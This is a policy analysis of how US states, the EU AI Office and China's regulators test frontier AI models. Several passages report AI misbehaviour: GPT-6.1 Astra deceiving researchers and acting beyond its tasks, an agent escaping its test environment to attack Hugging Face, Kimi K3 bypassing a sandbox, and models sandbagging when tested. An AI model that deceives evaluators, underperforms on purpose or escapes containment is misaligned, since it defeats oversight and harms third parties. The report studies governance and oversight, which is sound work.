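Self-assessment can stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters attributed the decision to the company's alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

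OpenAI gave up a valuable product because of its own test results, which is good evidence that its tests can affect its decisions. It is much weaker evidence that they catch every model that should not be released, because outsiders cannot see how close other models came to the same threshold. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish the results. A company must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model, so the public learns less about the models it holds back than about those it releases. Any assessment of the risks from using GPT-6.1 Astra internally would go to the Office of Emergency Services in a confidential summary.

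Soon afterwards David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism does not show that any particular report was wrong, but California and New York rely on documents of this kind, and he knew better than almost anyone how OpenAI produced them. His public resignation also reached people whom an employee's report to the Attorney General under SB 53 would not have reached. The Attorney General must withhold such reports from public records requests and, from 2027, publishes only anonymised, aggregated information about them.

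### The Hugging Face attack and the push for outside checks

The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in the rules on incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment by exploiting a software vulnerability and then reached the internet. In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI on behalf of several states, criticising the company for failing to confirm that the environment was secure.

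It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report this. Under the act, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer also counts, but only if the model uses it to get around controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in doing so shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone might not count under either rule.

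OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to the Ukrainian-language *OpenAI Calls on California to Strengthen Its AI Safety Bill* (Syzov, 2026), OpenAI wanted the state to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect them better against cyberattacks throughout development. These changes would extend the law to the period before release, when the attack happened, but developers would still do the monitoring themselves.

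Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to create a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared a separate Californian standard while national and international ones were still developing. OpenAI supported them. SB 53 still does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

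On 18 November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards. Developers would have to undergo independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. The state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input, and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law. If it did, California would no longer rely mainly on self-assessment.

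### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws if they obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the RAISE Act as part of a growing conflict between state and federal regulation. The order does not itself repeal either state's law, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Both states also let their offices accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents.

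OpenAI describes its approach as "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that could later become a national standard. In September 2026 it urged Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do. SB 53 is an obvious template for a national law, since New York has already copied much of it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, opposes using it this way. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports that concern, because OpenAI held the decisive evidence about the model's autonomy.

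## The EU AI Office's power to evaluate models itself

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office a Model Report with their own account of their tests. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has also had the power to test a model itself, even without the company's consent. Legally the power belongs to the European Commission, because the AI Act treats any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. By early December 2026 the Commission had demanded information from developers but had not announced an evaluation.

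### From a request for information to an evaluation

Articles 90 to 93 of the Act set out how the Office can go from suspecting a problem to testing a model, and then to issuing an order. Suppose a company releases a model in Europe and reports that the model broke into none of the ten hard networks among the forty practice networks in the earlier example. The Office suspects that the company did not try very hard to bring out the model's abilities.

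Under Article 91, the Office can require the company to hand over the documents the Act obliges it to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system, since the Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information. In the example, the company's records show that its testers allowed the model only 200 commands per attempt. The Office thinks this was too few, but it cannot learn from documents what the model would have done with 2,000.

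Under Article 92, the Office can test models itself on either of two grounds. It can evaluate any general-purpose model if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, and in this case the Act does not require it to request information first. On either ground, the Office must consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented, but does not need its approval.

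Under Article 90, a scientific panel can prompt the Office to investigate systemic risk by sending it a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The European Commission recruited 60 independent experts for the panel. They include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code's safety chapter, and Miles Brundage, whose proposal for outside audits is described earlier. The Office can also investigate without an alert, because Article 92 mentions alerts only as one reason to investigate.

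Before it demands access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards. The formal request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fine for refusing, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 lets the Commission tell a company to meet its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can order measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation by the Office under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. The company may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case without a finding that they broke the rules.

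The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 package of amendments to the Act, postponed many of the Act's other rules but did not change this power. The European Commission's *Article 92*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, marks no passage as new or amended. Christoph, writing during the negotiations, expected the package to increase the Office's workload. The draft made the Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms.

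### What the Commission can demand

Article 92 gives little detail on access beyond interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is much more specific. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and potentially more. The company must not impose technical or other limits that materially impede the evaluation.

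On paper, the AI Office can get more access to a closed model than any outside evaluator is known to have had at the start of 2026. A tester who can inspect the hosting infrastructure could, for example, check whether customers are using the same version that the Office tested. But the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a company could object to handing over its weights if the Office could answer its question through an interface.

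The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the model's responses. Otherwise, a company could make a thorough test impossible by slowing the connection, even if it never refused access. Testing a model on forty networks, with five attempts at each and up to 2,000 commands per attempt, could take as many as 400,000 commands. If the model took ten seconds per command and the testers ran them one at a time, the evaluation would last about 46 days without a break.

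Another rule lets the Commission require the company to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. A company that could read the test tasks might train its next model on them, and the Office could no longer trust that test. But switching off the logs removes a way of noticing when a test goes wrong. The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 both began during testing, so the Commission would need good monitoring and containment of its own.

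The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through a public call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or through ordinary procurement. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer over at least the previous 12 months.

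Checking experts' ties to developers could be awkward because the evaluators who know frontier models best have mostly gained their experience by working with the developers. METR, for example, has a team with employee-like access at Anthropic. The regulation requires the Commission to take such relationships into account but does not specify how close they can be. Too strict a reading would exclude many of the available experts, while a lenient one would leave the Office relying on people who need the developers' goodwill. Companies can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

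In an emergency, such as an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can order interim measures before it completes an evaluation. These include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the company has broken the Act.

### The information requests of 2026

The Commission began by sending information requests under Article 91 to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in late August, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents general-purpose AI providers, notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained that some developers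 received none because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

Virkkunen later said that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, and that several Chinese companies had received binding ones too (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions cover whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

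That question arose after Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests and the OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to a report carried by Euronext, and Commission officials said they would see whether a formal follow-up was necessary. The companies also voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin.

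The first ground for an Article 92 evaluation is that information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The companies' formal answers count as Article 91 information, but documents they volunteer do not. If the formal answers are inadequate, the Office can move on to testing.

The Commission's questions became more detailed in the autumn. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Most of the companies' answers are hard to check from documents alone. For example, OpenAI can describe a stronger test environment, but someone has to try to break out of it to know whether it works.

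The Commission's public statements have been tougher than its actions so far. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI providers to get their house in order and said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before. Three months later, it had still only asked questions.

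Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission had therefore not evaluated either company's models under Article 92 by then, and it has announced no such evaluation for any other developer.

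These proceedings are a step towards a fine and are distinct from an evaluation. Under the implementing regulation the Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings, so a test could come before, after or without them. If the Commission proposed a fine, the company would have at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each request for information or model access restarts this period, up to a limit that is normally ten years.

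### Whether the Act covers the attacks

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the two incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated *Article 92*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Both attacks happened during testing. If the models involved were still in development and not yet on the market, they were arguably not general-purpose AI models under the Act, and the developers would have had no duties under it for those models.

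People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the model's development, as well as from its release and use. That requirement would make little sense if nothing a company did before release could breach the Act.

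Neither reading is obviously right, and the answer may depend on facts that only the companies can supply. The exclusion covers only the period before a model reaches the market, so it would not apply to a model that was already on sale when its developer tested it. A prototype that the company later abandoned would be the hardest case for the Commission. A model that attacked someone during development and went on sale months later would fall between these two cases. The Commission could argue that the company's risk assessment for the release had to address the attack, even if the attack itself broke no rule.

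Another difficulty is that both incidents came before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Commission will have a stronger case if it relies on what the companies did afterwards, such as whether they updated their risk assessments and answered its questions fully.

Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a "general-purpose AI model", so the disputed exclusion could also prevent it from demanding access to an unreleased one. On that reading, the Office could not have insisted on testing GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026. It could first demand access to a new model on the day of release, at about the time the Model Report arrives. The public would already be using the model during the weeks an evaluation takes.

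The Act requires developers to test their models before release, but the Office may have to ask for permission to do so itself, as the UK AI Security Institute does. This limit is awkward for the Commission's own policy. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen said, "Testing models before they are released is key to reducing risk."

### ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

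An EU body other than the AI Office has tested some of the most capable models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, and then to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Regnier announced the second arrangement on 10 September 2026, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

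Access took months to arrange. In May, Regnier said that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, but that talks with Anthropic were not far enough along for him to speculate about it, according to KFGO. The Commission had not yet decided who would do the testing. Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital directorate as candidates, The Decoder reported. By June Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, but the agency received Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

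The evidence suggests these tests rested on the companies' consent, not on Article 92. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and said ENISA had "been granted access". He did not mention a decision ordering the company to provide it. Article 92 gives the power to evaluate models to the Commission and to experts it appoints, not to ENISA, and the talks began months before that power existed.

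The prospect of mandatory access may still have helped, though it is hard to tell how much difference the law made. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in June that access to models, where necessary, would become mandatory in August, and ENISA got Mythos 5 about five weeks after that date. But Anthropic had already made its offer by then, and OpenAI had volunteered in the spring.

Consent puts the developer in a stronger position than an Article 92 decision would, because the company can negotiate which version the testers see, whether its safeguards are on, and how long the testing lasts. ENISA's results also have less legal force. If the agency found that Mythos 5 could break into hospital networks by itself, the Commission could not treat that test as the evaluation it needs before it can order the company to reduce a systemic risk. It could use the finding as a reason to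 start such an evaluation, and ENISA's testers would presumably know what to test for.

Another possible reason to rely on agreement is that the Office's powers might not have covered Mythos 5. The Act covers providers that place models on the EU market, so the Office may have no power over a model that a company does not release there. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to a limited number of approved partners, and the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU, Cornelißen reports.

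### The Office's capacity to test

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's answer to the member of Parliament, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That is enough people to design a serious evaluation of one model, but not many for a unit that must also handle frameworks, Model Reports, incident reports and the answers to dozens of information requests.

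Christoph writes that the think tank Pour Demain recommended that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The safety unit is about a quarter of that size, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs. The Commission was expanding the Office at the end of July, according to Fortune (2026), and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation.

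The Office can also draw on outside experts, including the 60 members of the scientific panel. They have expertise in measuring capabilities, cyberattacks and safeguards, but most of them work in academia, they serve in a personal capacity, and advising on a test is a different job from spending several weeks running one. Christoph considers the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models even thinner than the Office's own staff. In July 2026 Virkkunen announced a call to build up the EU's evaluation capacity, especially in cybersecurity, and said that it should be operational by 2027, so the Office gained its legal power to evaluate models before much of the capacity that the Commission wants for using it.

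The Office can carry out at least the simpler kinds of test without much computing power of its own. The company can run the model on its own servers and give the Office a fast connection, so the Office needs machines only for the practice networks, the scaffolding and the scoring. If the Office or its experts took a copy of the weights, they would need hardware powerful enough to run a frontier model and a facility secure enough to protect the weights, which are among the most valuable files in the industry, from theft. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to check an expert's information security before appointing them. For a small Office, a controlled connection to weights that stay on the company's servers is probably more realistic.

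Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also noted that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

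The Office could start evaluating models without all the access that the rules allow. It could pick a few of the evaluations described in a company's Model Report, obtain the scripts and logs under Article 91, and rerun the evaluations on the released model under Article 92. Brundage and colleagues think this kind of months-long audit can catch a company reporting only its favourable results.

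## China's testing of models during filing

Unlike the EU AI Office, which has yet to announce an evaluation, Chinese regulators test models routinely. A company must complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it offers a chatbot or image generator to the public in mainland China, and officials try the service before they approve it. They mainly check whether the model produces prohibited content, especially about politics. The technical standard behind the filing contains no test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

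China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The law gives little detail about the state's part in this, and the article that creates the duty does not mention tests by regulators. Outsiders know about those tests mostly from people who have guided companies through them. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed several Chinese lawyers with this experience between April and June 2024, and their accounts sometimes conflicted. Sabio's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* (2026) is more recent, but it comes from AppInChina, a consultancy that sells help with filing.

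### From self-assessment to the public list

A company in China that has trained a new model and wants to launch a chatbot typically begins with an "algorithm filing", a procedure created in 2022 for recommendation algorithms. Lawyers told Bit Wise that this step is largely a formality. The 2022 rules let companies file up to ten working days after launch, so they gave regulators no chance to test anything beforehand. For a public chatbot, regulators then expect a second, much more demanding procedure, which lawyers call the "large model" filing. This procedure lacks formal rules, which one lawyer explained by saying: "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

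The company first has its model assessed. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, allows it to do this itself or hire an outside agency. The company must decide whether it meets each provision and supply evidence. If it does its own assessment, its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts must sign the report. A company that fails a provision can explain why another measure works equally well, or submit a plan for meeting the requirement later. The national standard that succeeded this document in 2025 has no rules on signatures or reports, so practice may have changed.

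The company then sends its documents to the CAC office in the province where it is registered. According to Bit Wise, these include the self-assessment report, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Regulators can therefore judge whether the questions were too easy. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires only a few samples from each evaluation. Sabio notes that China has no single public checklist for all provinces.

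Next, the company creates test accounts so that officials can use the model before launch. If the officials are dissatisfied with its answers, the company trains the model further and the officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Sabio writes that a common cause of delay is a mismatch between the paperwork and the product, for example when the self-assessment describes a control that does not work in the live service.

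Nobody has published the state's test, and the number of questions, the pass mark and the time officials spend on each model are unknown. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced the testing to other agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. Everyone interviewed agreed that content would be the main concern.

Accounts also differ on who does the testing. Some of Bit Wise's sources said provincial offices run their own tests, while others said they only forward documents to the national CAC. Both could be true if provinces work differently. Official notices are clear only about the last step, in which the national CAC completes each filing and adds the service to a public list. The company must then display the model's name and filing number in its product.

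The list includes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can change the model and try again, though some may spend a long time doing so. Sabio says that a full filing can take several months and that there is no national time limit. Without figures for abandoned or delayed filings, outsiders cannot tell how often the state's test keeps a model off the market.

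Scholars disagree about whether filing amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang has written that many companies merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The repeated rounds of testing support Sheehan's view, because a company that cannot launch until officials are satisfied needs their permission.

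The state's knowledge of a model may go out of date after approval. The 2025 standard requires a company to repeat its own assessment after important updates, and Sabio says the company must also complete a change procedure when its filing information changes. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 records one such change, when the list held more than 1,000 services. Developers update their models often, so most updates probably do not appear in the public record. It is unclear whether officials informally retest some updated models, though Bit Wise reports that they stay in contact with companies after launch.

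### Filing and registration

A company must complete a full filing if it develops a model, changes the parameters of an existing one, or runs an open-weight model on its own servers. Applications that send requests directly to a model that has already completed filing need only registration, a lighter procedure. If the Shanghai company's model is on the list, a travel app that uses it only needs to register with its local CAC office. If the travel company downloads the model and trains it further on holiday bookings, it will probably need its own filing. An app that relies on an overseas model without a Chinese filing generally cannot register.

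The latest totals, published on 20 November in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), are 1,245 services that had completed filing and 955 applications that had completed registration by 31 October. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals at the end of 2025 as 748 and 435.

The pace of filings also rose during 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports 48 new filings in January and February. There were 133 in September and October, or more than two a day. Most of these cannot be frontier models. The list includes image generators, office assistants and software that runs on phones, and Apple completed a filing for Apple Intelligence in 2026. The list therefore shows how much product testing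 Chinese regulators oversee, but it shows little about their experience with the most capable models.

Companies that skip the procedure risk losing their product. Sabio says that a 2026 CAC campaign targeted missing filings and registrations, among other things. Regulators acted against more than 14,000 AI products for various violations in the campaign's first stage, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026).

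### The standard for the company's own test

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It replaced the 2024 document as the technical baseline for filing and kept the same main thresholds. Both govern the provider's self-assessment. Regulators may use the new standard as a reference, so their own tests may resemble it, but it does not prescribe their questions.

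The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The other three groups cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of individual rights such as defamation, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks.

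The company builds one set of questions meant to provoke prohibited content, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The last set includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every political question. The company must update all three sets at least monthly.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
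|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 checked by software | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Questions to refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 questions | 300 | Model refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | Not applicable | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
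| Training data, checked by software | Not applicable | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The main text of the standard sets the 90% mark. The other figures in the table come from an appendix marked "for reference", whereas the 2024 document had them in its main text. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but a company that needs officials' approval still has good reason to meet the figures.

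The 90% mark applies to what the model produces before any filter acts on it. The standard also requires companies to screen what users type, using keywords or a separate classification model, so users may see far fewer prohibited answers. Companies must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

Some of the companies that take this test helped to write it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax are listed as drafting organisations, alongside universities and state bodies such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Industry often helps to draft technical standards, and its engineers know which tests are practical. But the companies also had an interest in thresholds that their models could reach.

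### What a score of 90% tells the regulator

Suppose the Shanghai company draws 1,000 questions and its model gives 900 acceptable answers. It has scored exactly 90%, but a different 1,000 questions of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different score. The standard error measures how large this variation typically is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or about 0.95 percentage points

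A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from roughly 88% to 92%. If the company repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true pass rate.

The test is fairly precise for a content test. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 88% would reach the 900 needed to pass only about three times in a hundred, while a model at exactly 90% would reach it about half the time. However, the standard does not limit how many samples a company may draw before it reports one. If the company with the 90% model drew three fresh samples and reported the best, it would have a nearly nine in ten chance of passing.

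The overall score is much less informative about any single risk. The bank needs only 50 questions on a risk such as incitement to subvert state power. If the bank holds 2,000 questions in total and only 50 on that risk, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of those. If the model answered 22 of the 25 acceptably, the confidence interval for its pass rate on that risk would run from about 70% to 96%.

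The pass mark also allows 100 bad answers. A model could give a prohibited answer to every question on four risks of that size and still pass if its other answers were acceptable. The refusal test might also miss a model that fails every question on a single risk. That test allows 15 failures in 300 questions, and a risk with the minimum of 20 questions in the bank of 500 would account for only about 12 of the 300. Officials who chose their own questions could easily find such a weakness, which is one reason for the state to test a model that has already passed the company's assessment.

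The interval applies only to questions of the kind in the bank, however large the sample. A score of 100% on politics, discrimination and copyright would not show whether the model could design a pathogen.

### Dangerous capabilities that the standard does not test

The 31 risks do not include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act without human control. The Shanghai company could complete the assessment without connecting its model to any of the forty practice networks from the earlier example.

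The 2024 document told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of models to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no tests for these risks, and the 2025 standard dropped the passage.

The refusal test may cover some dangerous requests, such as a question about making a bomb, which could fall under terrorism or violence. But a refusal is evidence about the model's safeguards, not its abilities. To measure its abilities, officials would need a helpful-only version, which test accounts for a finished product probably do not include.

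The distinction matters more for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain to stop refusing harmful requests. China's leading developers have published many of them. The filing duty applies to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, so it does not cover copies of a model used abroad. It also generally excludes systems that a company uses only for its own research. A developer could therefore run a model with dangerous abilities internally for months before any regulator saw it.

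A test of political content would not reveal whether a model can bypass a sandbox, or closed test environment. Moonshot AI appeared on the CAC's first consolidated list of filed services. In August 2026 its newer model Kimi K3 bypassed the sandbox that the UK AI Security Institute was using, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Foreign governments can test open-weight models without permission, as CAISI in the United States has done with several Chinese ones.

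### Chinese work on frontier risks

Chinese policymakers have taken these dangers seriously elsewhere. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, did not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. A second version in 2025 added a principle of preventing loss of control. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

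The third version appeared on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 developed it under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that obtain system permissions without authorisation, deceive their evaluators and hide their true abilities. It says some models noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, while others broke out of test environments and attacked real systems to improve their scores. The last description fits the Hugging Face attack, although the passage names no company. The framework also warns that AI agents might carry out cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task.

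These are the dangers that concern testers in Europe and the United States, and the framework recognises that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. It also notes that developers of open-weight models cannot update every copy, and that users may remove the safeguards. But the framework aims to build consensus on good practice, and does not require developers to pass a test for any of these abilities before release.

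In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable danger in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication. The laboratory tested a range of models against these lines and reported that none had crossed a red line. The laboratory has shown that Chinese institutions can run such evaluations, but developers can ignore its thresholds.

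In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. These included testing their models for safety before release. Signing did not lead to strong published frameworks. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were both near the bottom of the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades.

Outsiders can rarely check what the companies did. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, nine of which had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may well have run more tests privately. Any model behind a filed service should have gone through the content assessment,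 for example, but neither the company nor the CAC has to publish the score.

China's rules for AI agents come closer to requiring developers to address loss of control. Guidelines that the CAC issued with other bodies in May 2026 require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, The Straits Times reports. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. However, a duty to improve is hard to enforce without a test of whether a company has improved enough.

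None of these frameworks, commitments or guidelines currently requires a developer to prove before release that its model lacks a dangerous capability in biology, cyberattack or autonomy. A broader law could change this. According to Merits & Tree, China's state planning agency committed in July 2026 to speed up work on an AI law, and a foreign ministry official told the United Nations in August that research on legislation was accelerating.

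A new government benchmark seems likely to keep the focus on content. In July, a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build it (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). It will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 specific risks in five categories. The filing standard, which the centre helped to draft, also has 31 risks in five categories, so the two lists may be the same. The benchmark will add stress tests and attempts to bypass safeguards, which are useful for any kind of safety testing.

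### Testing experience or content control

One view is that filing has given China the most practical system of state testing of any government. Officials get access to services before launch, and a company that refuses cannot operate legally. Officials can also return a model for changes and review it again. The CAC's offices have overseen more than 1,200 completed filings. Bit Wise suggests that a licensing system could become a more powerful tool for governing future frontier risks. If Beijing decided to test every new model for help with biological weapons, it would already have a procedure and a sanction in place.

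The other view is that filing is content control and extends China's long-standing supervision of online platforms. The standard's largest question sets and its only compulsory keyword lists cover political content, other prohibited speech and discrimination. On this view, the thousand-odd approvals have given regulators experience in checking what chatbots say, but more approvals would not necessarily teach them to measure a model's hacking ability.

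The evidence supports the first view about powers and the second about skills. Access before launch and the power to delay a product are valuable whatever the test measures, and the UK and US bodies can get that access only by agreement. Some of the practical work also carries over, such as checking whether a safeguard exists in the live product and retesting after a company changes its model.

But evaluating dangerous capabilities requires specialists and elicitation that a content check does not. Many of the services on the list are too weak to pose frontier risks, so testing them provides little practice at this. If outside agencies do run the tests, some of the experience is theirs rather than the CAC's. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the regulator was struggling to keep up with filings, and the list has since grown more than sixfold.

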